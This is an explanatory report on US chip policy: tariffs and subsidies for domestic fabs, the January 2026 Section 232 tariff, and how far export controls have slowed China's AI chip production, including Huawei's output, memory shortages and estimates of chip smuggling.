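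Even a modest component tariff could change which chips manufacturers buy. If finished chips have the same 10% price gap that the BIS survey found for wafers, chips that cost $4.00 from China would cost about $4.44 from another supplier. A duty of around 11% on the Chinese chips would close that gap and add only 44 cents to the cost of the router. If the Chinese discount were larger, the tariff would have to be higher.

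A tariff on the Chinese chips inside imported products would be hard to apply because many manufacturers buy circuit boards or whole modules without knowing which foundry made each part. A chip sold under an American brand may come from a Chinese foundry, or the reverse. Customs officers can't tell where a chip was made by looking at a sealed router, so they would depend on suppliers' declarations, and importers would have a reason to understate the value of the Chinese parts. Congress could start with products that contain few chips, or with sensitive products such as network equipment. Companies could also reuse records from the inquiries that suppliers must make for the federal purchasing ban.

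USTR might also lack the authority to act without Congress. Section 301 allows duties on the goods of the country under investigation, and a router from a Vietnamese factory normally counts as Vietnamese. Another part of the statute allows action against any goods on a non-discriminatory basis. USTR could rely on that part, but its argument might not succeed. Congress could settle the question by passing a law.

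Meanwhile, the administration has proposed tariffs on finished goods for a different reason. On 25 November 2026, a week after Trump and Xi met (The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026)), USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had excess manufacturing capacity. Most Chinese goods would face a tariff of up to 20%, including an existing duty over forced labour, while some would face up to 10% and others none, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). The proposed tariffs are not in force, and hearings begin on 25 January 2027. China's commerce ministry called overcapacity a pretext for protectionism and said the investigation violated World Trade Organization rules (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026)).

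The proposed tariffs may do little about chips. *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (안, 2026) reports that the notice for South Korea exempts IT equipment as well as semiconductors, which are exempt because Section 232 already covers them. If the notice for China has similar exemptions, many products that contain Chinese chips would escape the tariffs. The tariffs would also target Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, whose chipmakers would have to supply buyers who leave Chinese suppliers. *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (Gundermann, 2026) argues that the tariffs will hurt American efforts against global excess capacity. The rate would also depend on where a product comes from, regardless of the chips inside it. A Vietnamese router maker would pay the same rate with a Chinese chip as with an American one, so the tariffs would give it no reason to switch.

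## The arguments over subsidies and tariffs to rebuild US chipmaking

A tariff on Chinese chips can push American buyers towards other suppliers, but many of those suppliers also manufacture abroad. The United States uses roughly a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, according to a presidential proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). The Biden administration tried to raise that share mainly with subsidies. The Trump administration has kept most of the subsidies, turned some into government shareholdings, and threatened tariffs on companies that manufacture elsewhere.

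### Grants, tax credits and shareholdings

The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion for companies to build and expand chip factories in the United States, including $2 billion for older chips. The Commerce Department negotiated each grant separately and generally aimed to cover 5–15% of a project's capital cost. TSMC, for example, won $6.6 billion towards three Arizona fabs that it then expected to cost more than $65 billion. The department pays in instalments as a company reaches agreed milestones. Companies may not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and those with grants above $150 million had to agree to share some of their cash flow with the government if a project did much better than forecast.

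The act also created a tax credit for building and equipping chip factories. Congress raised it from 25% to 35% in July 2025, for plant and equipment that enter service after 2025. The credit has no overall limit, and a company that owes no tax can take it in cash. On $20 billion of eligible spending it is worth $7 billion, compared with $1 billion to $3 billion for a typical grant. The 2025 law kept a deadline of 31 December 2026 for starting construction, so projects started later qualify only if Congress has extended the deadline.

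Officials can refuse a grant to a company that would build without one, but they have to guess which companies those are, and every applicant has a reason to mislead them. The tax credit does not require that judgement, so companies have less to lobby over once Congress has set the terms. However, it also pays companies that would have built anyway.

In August 2025 the government converted unpaid grants to Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company. That December it signed a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing light sources for lithography. Senator Bernie Sanders supported the Intel deal because he believed taxpayers who fund a company should share in its profits. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposed it because he expected politics to influence Intel's business decisions. The government also has a conflict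 of interest, since it sets tariffs and grants export licences that affect Intel's competitors. When shares replace a grant that the government had already promised, the company gets no additional money to build with.

### A 25% tariff on two chips

The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps* explains that the Commerce Department must investigate imports before the president can impose a Section 232 tariff on them. The department's chip investigation covered bare wafers, older chips, leading-edge chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. The tariff Trump imposed on 15 January 2026 applies to only a small part of that range.

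An importer owes the 25% only on products in three customs categories for computers and their parts, and only if they contain a processor in one of two narrow bands:

| Band | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 (15,824 TPP) |
| Second | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X (20,912 TPP) |

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* names both chips as examples. Nvidia's newer B200 is too powerful to fall in either band.

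Even an H200 is exempt from the tariff if the buyer will use it in an American data centre, for repairs or research in the United States, in a startup, in the public sector, or in consumer or industrial products outside data centres. The Commerce Secretary can add other uses. The data-centre exception applies only to sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. That much power could run roughly 70,000 H200s if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Smaller commercial sites must pay the tariff unless they qualify under another exception.

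White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the January tariff as covering products not intended for use in the United States. In practice that mainly means H200s on their way to China. Companies that import goods and then re-export them can often reclaim the duty, but the proclamation rules this out. The tariff therefore works mostly as a charge on sales to China and gives companies almost no reason to build a fab in America.

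About $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026 almost entirely free of the tariff. In *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, Hsiao (2026) attributes this to the data-centre exception. The exception is probably only part of the explanation, because servers with Blackwell chips exceed the tariff's performance bands and would enter free anyway. Ending the exception would not tax these servers unless the administration also widened the bands.

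### The broader tariff

The January proclamation described a second phase, to follow trade negotiations, in which the United States would impose "significant" tariffs on a much wider range of chips. Companies that invest in American production would get relief. In an interview on 2 September, reported in The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick confirmed that the administration was working on this and summarised it as "if you build here, you don't pay". The same article relays two options from Politico. One would extend the duties to goods that contain chips, such as laptops, games consoles and servers. The other would set separate rates and quotas for each country.

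An agreement with Taiwan gives some idea of how the relief could work. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, with at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees from Taiwan, and get better treatment under Section 232 in return for verified new capacity, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual Track Approach*. Under the terms that the Commerce Department published in January 2026, a company building an American fab can import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of these duties during construction. The allowance falls to 1.5 times once the fab is finished, so a company has to start another fab to keep the larger allowance. For a fab of 20,000 wafers a month, the company could import 50,000 duty-free wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterward.

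The broader tariff was still only a threat on 6 December 2026. The Commerce Department was due to give the president a report on data-centre chips by 1 July but had not published one by 27 August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). On 4 December, after a groundbreaking ceremony at TSMC's Arizona site, Trump warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) describes the remark as new pressure on Samsung and SK Hynix.

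USTR has separately proposed tariffs over excess manufacturing capacity. Taiwan's rate would be up to 15%, with 25% as an alternative, but USTR planned to exempt chips, computers and servers, according to SETN's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*. Power and cooling equipment would be exempt only for use in civil aircraft, so companies building data centres could still pay more for it.

### Why the market may build too little

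Suppose an American company could protect itself against a stoppage in chip supplies from Taiwan by paying an extra $1 billion a year for chips from Arizona. A stoppage would cost the company $20 billion and the rest of the economy $80 billion. If a stoppage has a 2% chance of happening each year, the protection is worth $400 million a year to the company and $2 billion a year to the country. The company will turn down the protection even though the country would gain from it, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

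A sceptic can reply that companies already have a strong reason to prepare for a shortage, because a company with chips when its rivals have none could charge very high prices for its products. But companies can foresee that the government would probably ration chips or limit prices in an emergency. They also have to survive the years without a shortage, when a rival using cheaper Taiwanese chips can undercut them.

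Supporters also point out that other governments pay companies to build fabs. In a 2020 study with the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents companies that collect the subsidies, the Boston Consulting Group estimated that building and running a fab for ten years cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. It attributed 40–70% of the difference to government incentives. On those figures, matching foreign subsidies would close roughly half of the gap, and the rest comes from wages, construction and other costs. But matching can lead governments to bid against each other for fabs that companies would have to build somewhere anyway.

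A third argument for subsidies is that fabs do better in clusters. A fab needs technicians who have worked on similar lines, suppliers of very pure chemicals, and engineers who can repair a broken machine within hours. These people and firms prefer places that already have several fabs, and chipmakers prefer places that already have these people and firms, so nobody wants to go first. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2023) counts such coordination failures among the main justifications for government help. If the argument holds for chips, a temporary subsidy could start a cluster that later survives without the subsidy.

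The evidence that nearby fabs learn from each other is weaker than one might expect. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied memory chips from 1974 to 1992 and found that companies learned about three times as much from their own production as from a rival's. They learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, also found large international spillovers, and less learning from production than is commonly believed. If American fabs can learn from Taiwanese ones at a distance, learning is a poor reason for subsidizing a move of production to the United States. These findings have little bearing on repair engineers and chemical suppliers, who do have to be close to the fabs.

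### Higher costs and wasted subsidies

Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that the American effort would be an expensive "exercise in futility", and that manufacturing in the United States cost about 50% more than in Taiwan. TSMC's experience in the United States was with a fab for older chips, so the figure may not apply to the newest ones. But higher running costs are a problem for any plan based on one-off payments, because a grant can help build a fab without making its wafers competitive over the next 20 years.

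Tariffs could cover a lasting cost gap, but they charge chip users far more than a subsidy costs taxpayers when most chips are imports. Take 100 chips that cost $100 each abroad and $130 each at home, with American fabs supplying 10 of them:

- A subsidy of $30 for each American chip costs taxpayers $300.
- A 30% tariff raises the price of all 100 chips to $130, which costs buyers $3,000. American fabs receive $300 of that and the Treasury receives $2,700.

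The example assumes that importers pass on the whole tariff and that buyers don't cut back. The government could return the $2,700 through lower taxes, but companies that use chips would still face higher prices than their competitors abroad. In 1991 the United States put a duty of about 63% on advanced laptop screens from Japan. Computer companies moved laptop assembly abroad, where they could use the same screens duty-free, and the government revoked the duty two years later. A tariff on bare chips but not on finished routers gives router makers the same incentive to move assembly abroad.

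The largest estimate of harm comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for technology companies. Its *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would act like a 15.6% tax on building data centres. The tariff would put at risk 474,000 jobs and about $900 billion of investment planned for 2027–2031, or $180 billion a year. The association estimated half as much harm in June and attributes the increase partly to bigger construction plans.

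The annual figure of $180 billion is $900 billion divided by five, so it counts every dollar at risk as lost. Some companies would delay their projects or accept lower profits instead of cancelling. The calculation also does not subtract tariff revenue or the value of any production that moves to America, so the figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

CCIA makes a better point about shortages. A tariff meant to protect domestic factories from a glut makes little sense for AI servers while buyers can't get enough of them. New American fabs take years to open, and until they do, a tariff would mainly raise the servers' price. Tariff relief for companies that build in the United States would reduce that increase, since TSMC makes most of the processors and is building in Arizona.

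Critics of subsidies worry more about who gets the money. The Cato Institute's *Questioning Industrial Policy* (Lincicome and Zhu 2021) argues that governments don't know enough to choose the right projects and that political pressure distorts their choices. The Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE), a think tank that generally favours open trade, is less critical of subsidies. Its *Scoring 50 Years of US Industrial Policy* (Hufbauer and Jung 2021) graded 18 American programmes and concluded that protection from imports seldom succeeds, while government support for research has the best record. PIIE researchers later expected the CHIPS Act to increase American production. Someone who accepts the PIIE findings could support the research money and some of the grants but reject the tariffs.

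Nobody can observe what companies would have built without subsidies. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, more than two years before the CHIPS Act passed, but it was already counting on support from the federal government and Arizona, so the timing doesn't settle whether it needed the grant. Subsidies probably change the size and timing of such projects more often than they determine whether a company builds.

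The administration likes tariff threats mainly because they cost taxpayers nothing if companies respond by building plants in the US. The threats are less convincing to a company that doubts the tariffs will last. SK Hynix broke ground on a $4 billion memory packaging plant in Indiana in August 2026, but it expects mass production there only in the second half of 2029, after Trump's term ends in January. Chinese analysts quoted in *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026) doubt that tariffs alone can reshape the industry and expect them to distort investment. China has an interest in the question, since it would lose sales if the analysts were wrong, but PIIE's historical review gives some support to their doubts.

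Export controls can also undermine the effort to attract factories. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK Hynix, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND memory plants in New York, paid for partly with revenue from a larger factory in Dalian, China. Lee reports that Washington did not approve the American equipment for Dalian, and Solidigm dropped the New York plants. A tariff would have made it more expensive for Solidigm not to build in the US, but it would not have replaced the revenue expected from Dalian.

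### Different problems for older and leading-edge chips

Most production of leading-edge chips is in one place, which makes the supply vulnerable. Customers want more of these chips than TSMC can make, and TSMC earns large profits, so a new fab in Arizona does not need protection from low prices, but it does need someone to cover the extra cost of building there instead of in Taiwan. A grant or tax credit covers that cost directly, and the government can stop paying once the fab exists if customers will accept somewhat higher prices afterwards.

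For older chips, the problem is low Chinese prices. A carmaker that saves a few cents by switching to a Chinese chip has no reason to consider whether its previous supplier needed the order to stay open. Construction subsidies do little for that supplier, because an owner who expects to lose money on every wafer will not want a second fab even at a 35% discount. Tariffs on Chinese chips or long-term purchase commitments address the problem better. The January tariff does not help, because older chips fall far outside the performance range it covers.

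The need for such help also changes with the market. When foundries were half empty in 2023, a purchase commitment could have kept a production line running. In late 2026, demand is much stronger and many producers can survive on ordinary orders. A permanent tariff would keep raising prices for buyers even in years when suppliers don't need help.

Stockpiles are a plausible alternative for older chips because many designs stay in use for a decade or more. For a carmaker that builds 1 million cars a year with $600 of older chips in each, six months' supply would cost $300 million. If annual financing, storage and waste came to 8% of that, keeping the stock would cost $24 million a year, or $24 a car. The stock could carry the company through a short embargo, but not through the two or three years it takes to build a new specialised line. Some custom chips would also become useless when the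 company changed its designs.

AI accelerators are much harder to stockpile. They lose value as better ones appear, and storing them while they are scarce leaves fewer available to use.

Factories in allied countries could reduce the risk for both advanced and older chips at a lower cost than American ones. TSMC already has a fab in Japan and is building one in Germany, and Samsung makes advanced chips in South Korea. For older chips, where the fear is dependence on China, a supplier in Germany or Japan is nearly as good as one in Texas. But Japan and South Korea are close enough to Taiwan that a war there could also disrupt their production or shipping of leading-edge chips. An ally might also serve its own industries first in an emergency, which is a reason to want at least some capacity at home.

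### When the spending would pay for itself

Suppose subsidies cost the country $10 billion a year and would avoid a tenth of the damage from a chip crisis. If the crisis would cost $1 trillion, the subsidies would save $100 billion when it came. They break even if the yearly chance of the crisis is:

$10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $1 trillion) = 10%

If a crisis would cause a loss of $3 trillion, the same spending breaks even at a yearly chance of about 3.3%. These figures are illustrative, although published estimates of the losses from a war over Taiwan run into the trillions. A yearly chance of 10% means about a 65% chance of at least one crisis in ten years, while 3.3% a year means about 29%. Someone who thinks a crisis is unlikely but would be extremely costly can therefore support the spending.

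Two of the critics' objections raise the threshold considerably:

| Assumption | Break-even for a $1 trillion loss | Break-even for a $3 trillion loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending avoids 10% of the loss | 10% a year | 3.3% a year |
| Companies would have built half of the fabs anyway, so spending avoids 5% | 20% a year | 6.7% a year |
| Stockpiles and allied fabs already avoid 6%, so spending adds only 4% | 25% a year | 8.3% a year |

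The calculation leaves out the delay before a new fab produces anything, which makes the early years of spending look better than they are. It also leaves out any value in avoiding a disaster beyond the average loss prevented. People buy fire insurance even though it costs them more, on average, than it pays out, and a country might reasonably do the same.

The sums are smaller for older chips. If a Chinese cut-off would cost $100 billion and had a 10% chance of happening each year, a programme that avoided a tenth of the loss would be worth at most $1 billion a year. That could pay for purchase commitments and some stockpiles, but very few new fabs.

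## Whether the export controls have slowed China

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI accelerators in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. They will have less than 4% of the computing power of the accelerators Nvidia ships that year, according to *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Supporters of selling chips to China can cite Huawei's growth, and their opponents can cite the 4%, but neither figure shows what China would have had without the controls.

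There is a fairly strong case that the controls have held back Chinese chip production, because Chinese manufacturers are short of the machines and memory that the United States and its allies withhold. It is much harder to tell whether they have held back Chinese AI models.

### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second by the 1,979 trillion of Nvidia's H100. An H200 also counts as one, because it has the same processor with more memory. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, manages about 1,000 trillion and counts as half. The H100 began shipping in 2022, which puts Huawei about four years behind. The estimates for 2026 are:

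- Huawei: 1.5 million chips ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents
- Nvidia: 5.9 million chips ≈ 23 million H100-equivalents

Huawei's share is therefore about 3.8% of Nvidia's output, though it could be as high as 6% within Epoch AI's margin of error. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. The Institute for Progress had forecast that China would make 1–2% as much computing power as all American companies. That forecast looks slightly low but roughly right.

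Some supporters of the controls have overstated the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times Epoch AI's 2026 figure would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia will ship this year.

Comparing chips by operations per second overstates Huawei's performance in one respect, because Nvidia's more mature software gets more useful work out of each chip. But it can understate Huawei's value for work that depends on memory speed. The version of the Ascend 950 with the fastest memory reads it at half the speed of Nvidia's B300, and Epoch AI assumes that it costs about half as much, so the two may offer the same value for money on such work. Huawei also connects more chips into one fast system, 384 today and a planned 8,192 by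 the end of the year, against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. However, data travelling between distant chips in the planned system will share congested links, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge its performance.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre Huawei runs at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and other evidence. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger's equipment needs 170 megawatts before cooling, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so China's weaker chips also use more electricity for the same computing power.

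### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production more than anything else in 2026. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each source of memory can support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
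| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Foreign HBM therefore supports about 43% of the computing power that Huawei will make this year. The amount smuggled is highly uncertain, because Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the American restrictions took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. So the memory rule of December 2024 has taken about two years to reduce supply, and Huawei's 2025 output is weak evidence of whether the rule works.

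Chinese production is growing quickly from a low base. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to raise the number of wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's advantage over a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into the amount of usable memory each company has and the computing power each gets from a gigabyte of it:

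- 2026: 73 times the memory × 2.7 times the computing power per gigabyte ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 times the memory × 9 times the computing power per gigabyte ≈ 100

By this estimate, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The estimate is probably too low as a forecast because it leaves out chips with ordinary memory, which make up half of Huawei's units this year. Including 750,000 of those chips at today's performance would raise Huawei's total by nearly 40%, but the total would still be below 2% of Nvidia's.

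Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only 12–18% as much in 2030 as Nvidia will in 2028, even in an optimistic case where China makes 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as at the end of 2026.

### SMIC's yields and the missing lithography machines

A foundry's yield is the share of its chips that work. SMIC does not publish its yields at 7 nm, so outsiders have to infer them. If defects fall at random, a larger die (a single piece of silicon) is more likely to catch one:

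yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. That implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre, and the same defect rate gives these yields for larger dies:

| Die | Area | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% |
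| Near the largest possible | 800 mm² | 12% |

Huawei's designs suggest that yield is a problem. Huawei reportedly obtained many of the 910C's dies from TSMC through another company, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. The 950's dies are about 40% smaller. At the defect rate in the table, this would more than triple the number of good dies from each wafer, because more dies fit and a larger share of them work. Huawei would have less reason to make the dies so much smaller if it were confident in SMIC's yield.

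*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes SMIC as China's only foundry at the 7 nm level. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase that density by about 20%. It will still rely on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which need repeated passes that take time and can introduce errors.

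Epoch AI does not expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines in useful numbers before 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. Hsiao (2026) found in August that Chinese foundries still lagged in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and leading-edge production (*China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*). In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a commenter on the AI 2027 forecasts accepts that China will be well behind in 2027 but sees a serious chance that it will overtake the United States after 2030 if it masters EUV and American companies run short of power.

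Huawei is also trying to work around the problem by stacking one layer of logic on top of another. It reports that its first stacked phone processor, in 2026, fits 54% more transistors into the same area and uses 41% less power. It doesn't plan a stacked AI chip until 2030, because large dies run hotter and fail more often. Most of the machines that bond the layers fall outside the export controls. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. As opponents of the controls would expect, the controls have probably pushed Chinese money towards stacking, where China is relatively strong. But stacking would be attractive even without the controls, and Nvidia plans to use it by 2028.

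### Whether denial has strengthened Huawei

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has passed Nvidia, at least on paper, as China's main source of new AI computing power. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (June 2026) describes Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon as set to dominate the country's AI servers. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Supporters of selling US chips to China predicted that Huawei would overtake Nvidia there, but this follows almost automatically once Nvidia's Chinese sales fall close to zero.

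They also predicted that captive customers would improve Huawei's software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. More recently, the Chinese company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and beginning to train them. The Ascend 950 supports the way of organising calculations that CUDA uses, which should make it easier to move code from Nvidia's chips.

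Huawei's software is improving, and the controls have given Chinese engineers a reason to work on it. Epoch AI still puts it years behind Nvidia's CUDA and finds that Chinese laboratories choose Nvidia when they can get it. Huawei is looking for customers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but it has few chips to spare.

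### China's share of the world's computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and data on domestic production that about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a 10% share would be about 2 million.

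Chinese figures are lower but not drastically different. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China's official count reached 788 quintillion 16-bit operations a second in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100s, and that the research firm IDC projected the equivalent of about 1.05 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.2 million at that date, excluding smuggled chips. The near match is some reason to trust the estimates, though the two counts may not cover the same machines. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because public information is limited.

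Estimating the controls' effect requires comparing China's 10% share with what it would have been without them. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China and other affected countries had contributed 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If China alone had kept a 20% share, it would now have about 4 million H100-equivalents instead of 2 million. That probably overstates the effect, because American spending on data centres has grown so fast that China's share might have fallen anyway.

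Export licence applications are more direct evidence of a shortage. Companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Some applicants may have asked for more than they expected to sell.

If the approved chips were mostly H200s, they would equal Huawei's entire output for 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". Beijing has also discouraged purchases. China's computing power over the next year therefore depends about as much on whether these chips arrive as on what Huawei does.

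### How many chips were smuggled

In a CNAS working paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the AI-training computing power China acquired that year.

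They started from investigations by six news organisations and their own search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, which they called patchy and probably unreliable data. Several brokers can advertise the same chips, for example. Their statistical model then multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's yearly sales. The ranges are very wide, at about 38–150 sellers and 204–12,000 chips each. Taking the geometric middle of both gives a result close to theirs:

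75 sellers × 1,560 chips ≈ 117,000 chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended this method to the end of 2025 and added a second one. It collected public allegations about missing or diverted chips, covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and discounted them for false claims and chips that never reached China. It then scaled up the remainder on the assumption that investigators had found about a quarter of the trade. Combining both methods gave a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

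The detection rate is close to a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed anything from 10% to 80%. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but this adds little independent support because it builds on the CNAS figure. Trade statistics are a better check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

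These figures weaken one argument for the controls, Amodei's view that even $10 billion of chips would be hard to hide. At the price implied by the largest prosecution, about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would be worth $11.7 billion over two years. The controls leaked badly but still reduced supply. Even with smuggling on that scale, China had only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

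### The Supermicro case and Megaspeed

The largest prosecution, the $2.5 billion Supermicro case, began in March 2026. One of the three original defendants, a broker, signed a plea agreement in September. On 8 December prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. They accuse Shao of paying for servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and helping to send them to China. Shao allegedly also owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems (Farrell 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). The Supermicro co-founder in the case has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, while Shao and another defendant are fugitives (Scribner 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*).

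Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI counted the missing 50,000 separately from the Supermicro servers, and the two cases made up nearly 90% of its list of allegations. The new indictment connects the two cases. If some of the missing processors were in those servers, Epoch AI counted them twice and its estimate is somewhat too high.

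The investigation also shows how slow enforcement is. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The first charges mentioning Megaspeed came about 18 months later. It could have moved or resold any diverted chips long before then.

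Jensen Huang had long maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department contradicted him, according to Quartz. Huang briefly resigned in November after revelations of an affair with Alice Huang, a Singaporean executive accused of being a Chinese spy. Her career matches that of an unnamed Megaspeed executive in the indictment, Farrell reports. Prosecutors have not charged her, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law. He has since acknowledged that some Nvidia chips reached China illegally.

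The affair made a technical question about enforcement political. Democrats on two House committees demanded records on whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether officials had halted the inquiry. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records, which show that approved buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) describes divisions within the Trump administration. The House and Senate put the three export control bills into their defence drafts on the day of the new indictment.

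### Computing power rented abroad

None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that was generally legal until the rule of November 2026. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is hard to believe, because it would mean Chinese customers were using more than half of the roughly 16 million held by the main American cloud companies. But even the lower figure is about as large as Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling.

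If Chinese companies rented that minimum, they had about a third more computing power than the chips in China alone provided. The largest gap in the evidence is how much they rented, which the American cloud companies could count but don't publish.

### Why the gap between AI models settles little

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six to nine months, according to estimates a group of senators cited in November 2026. *US vs China*, an anonymous website quoting Stanford's 2026 AI Index, puts the gap on one performance measure at 2.7 percentage points, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023. Such scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, so the estimate in months is more useful.

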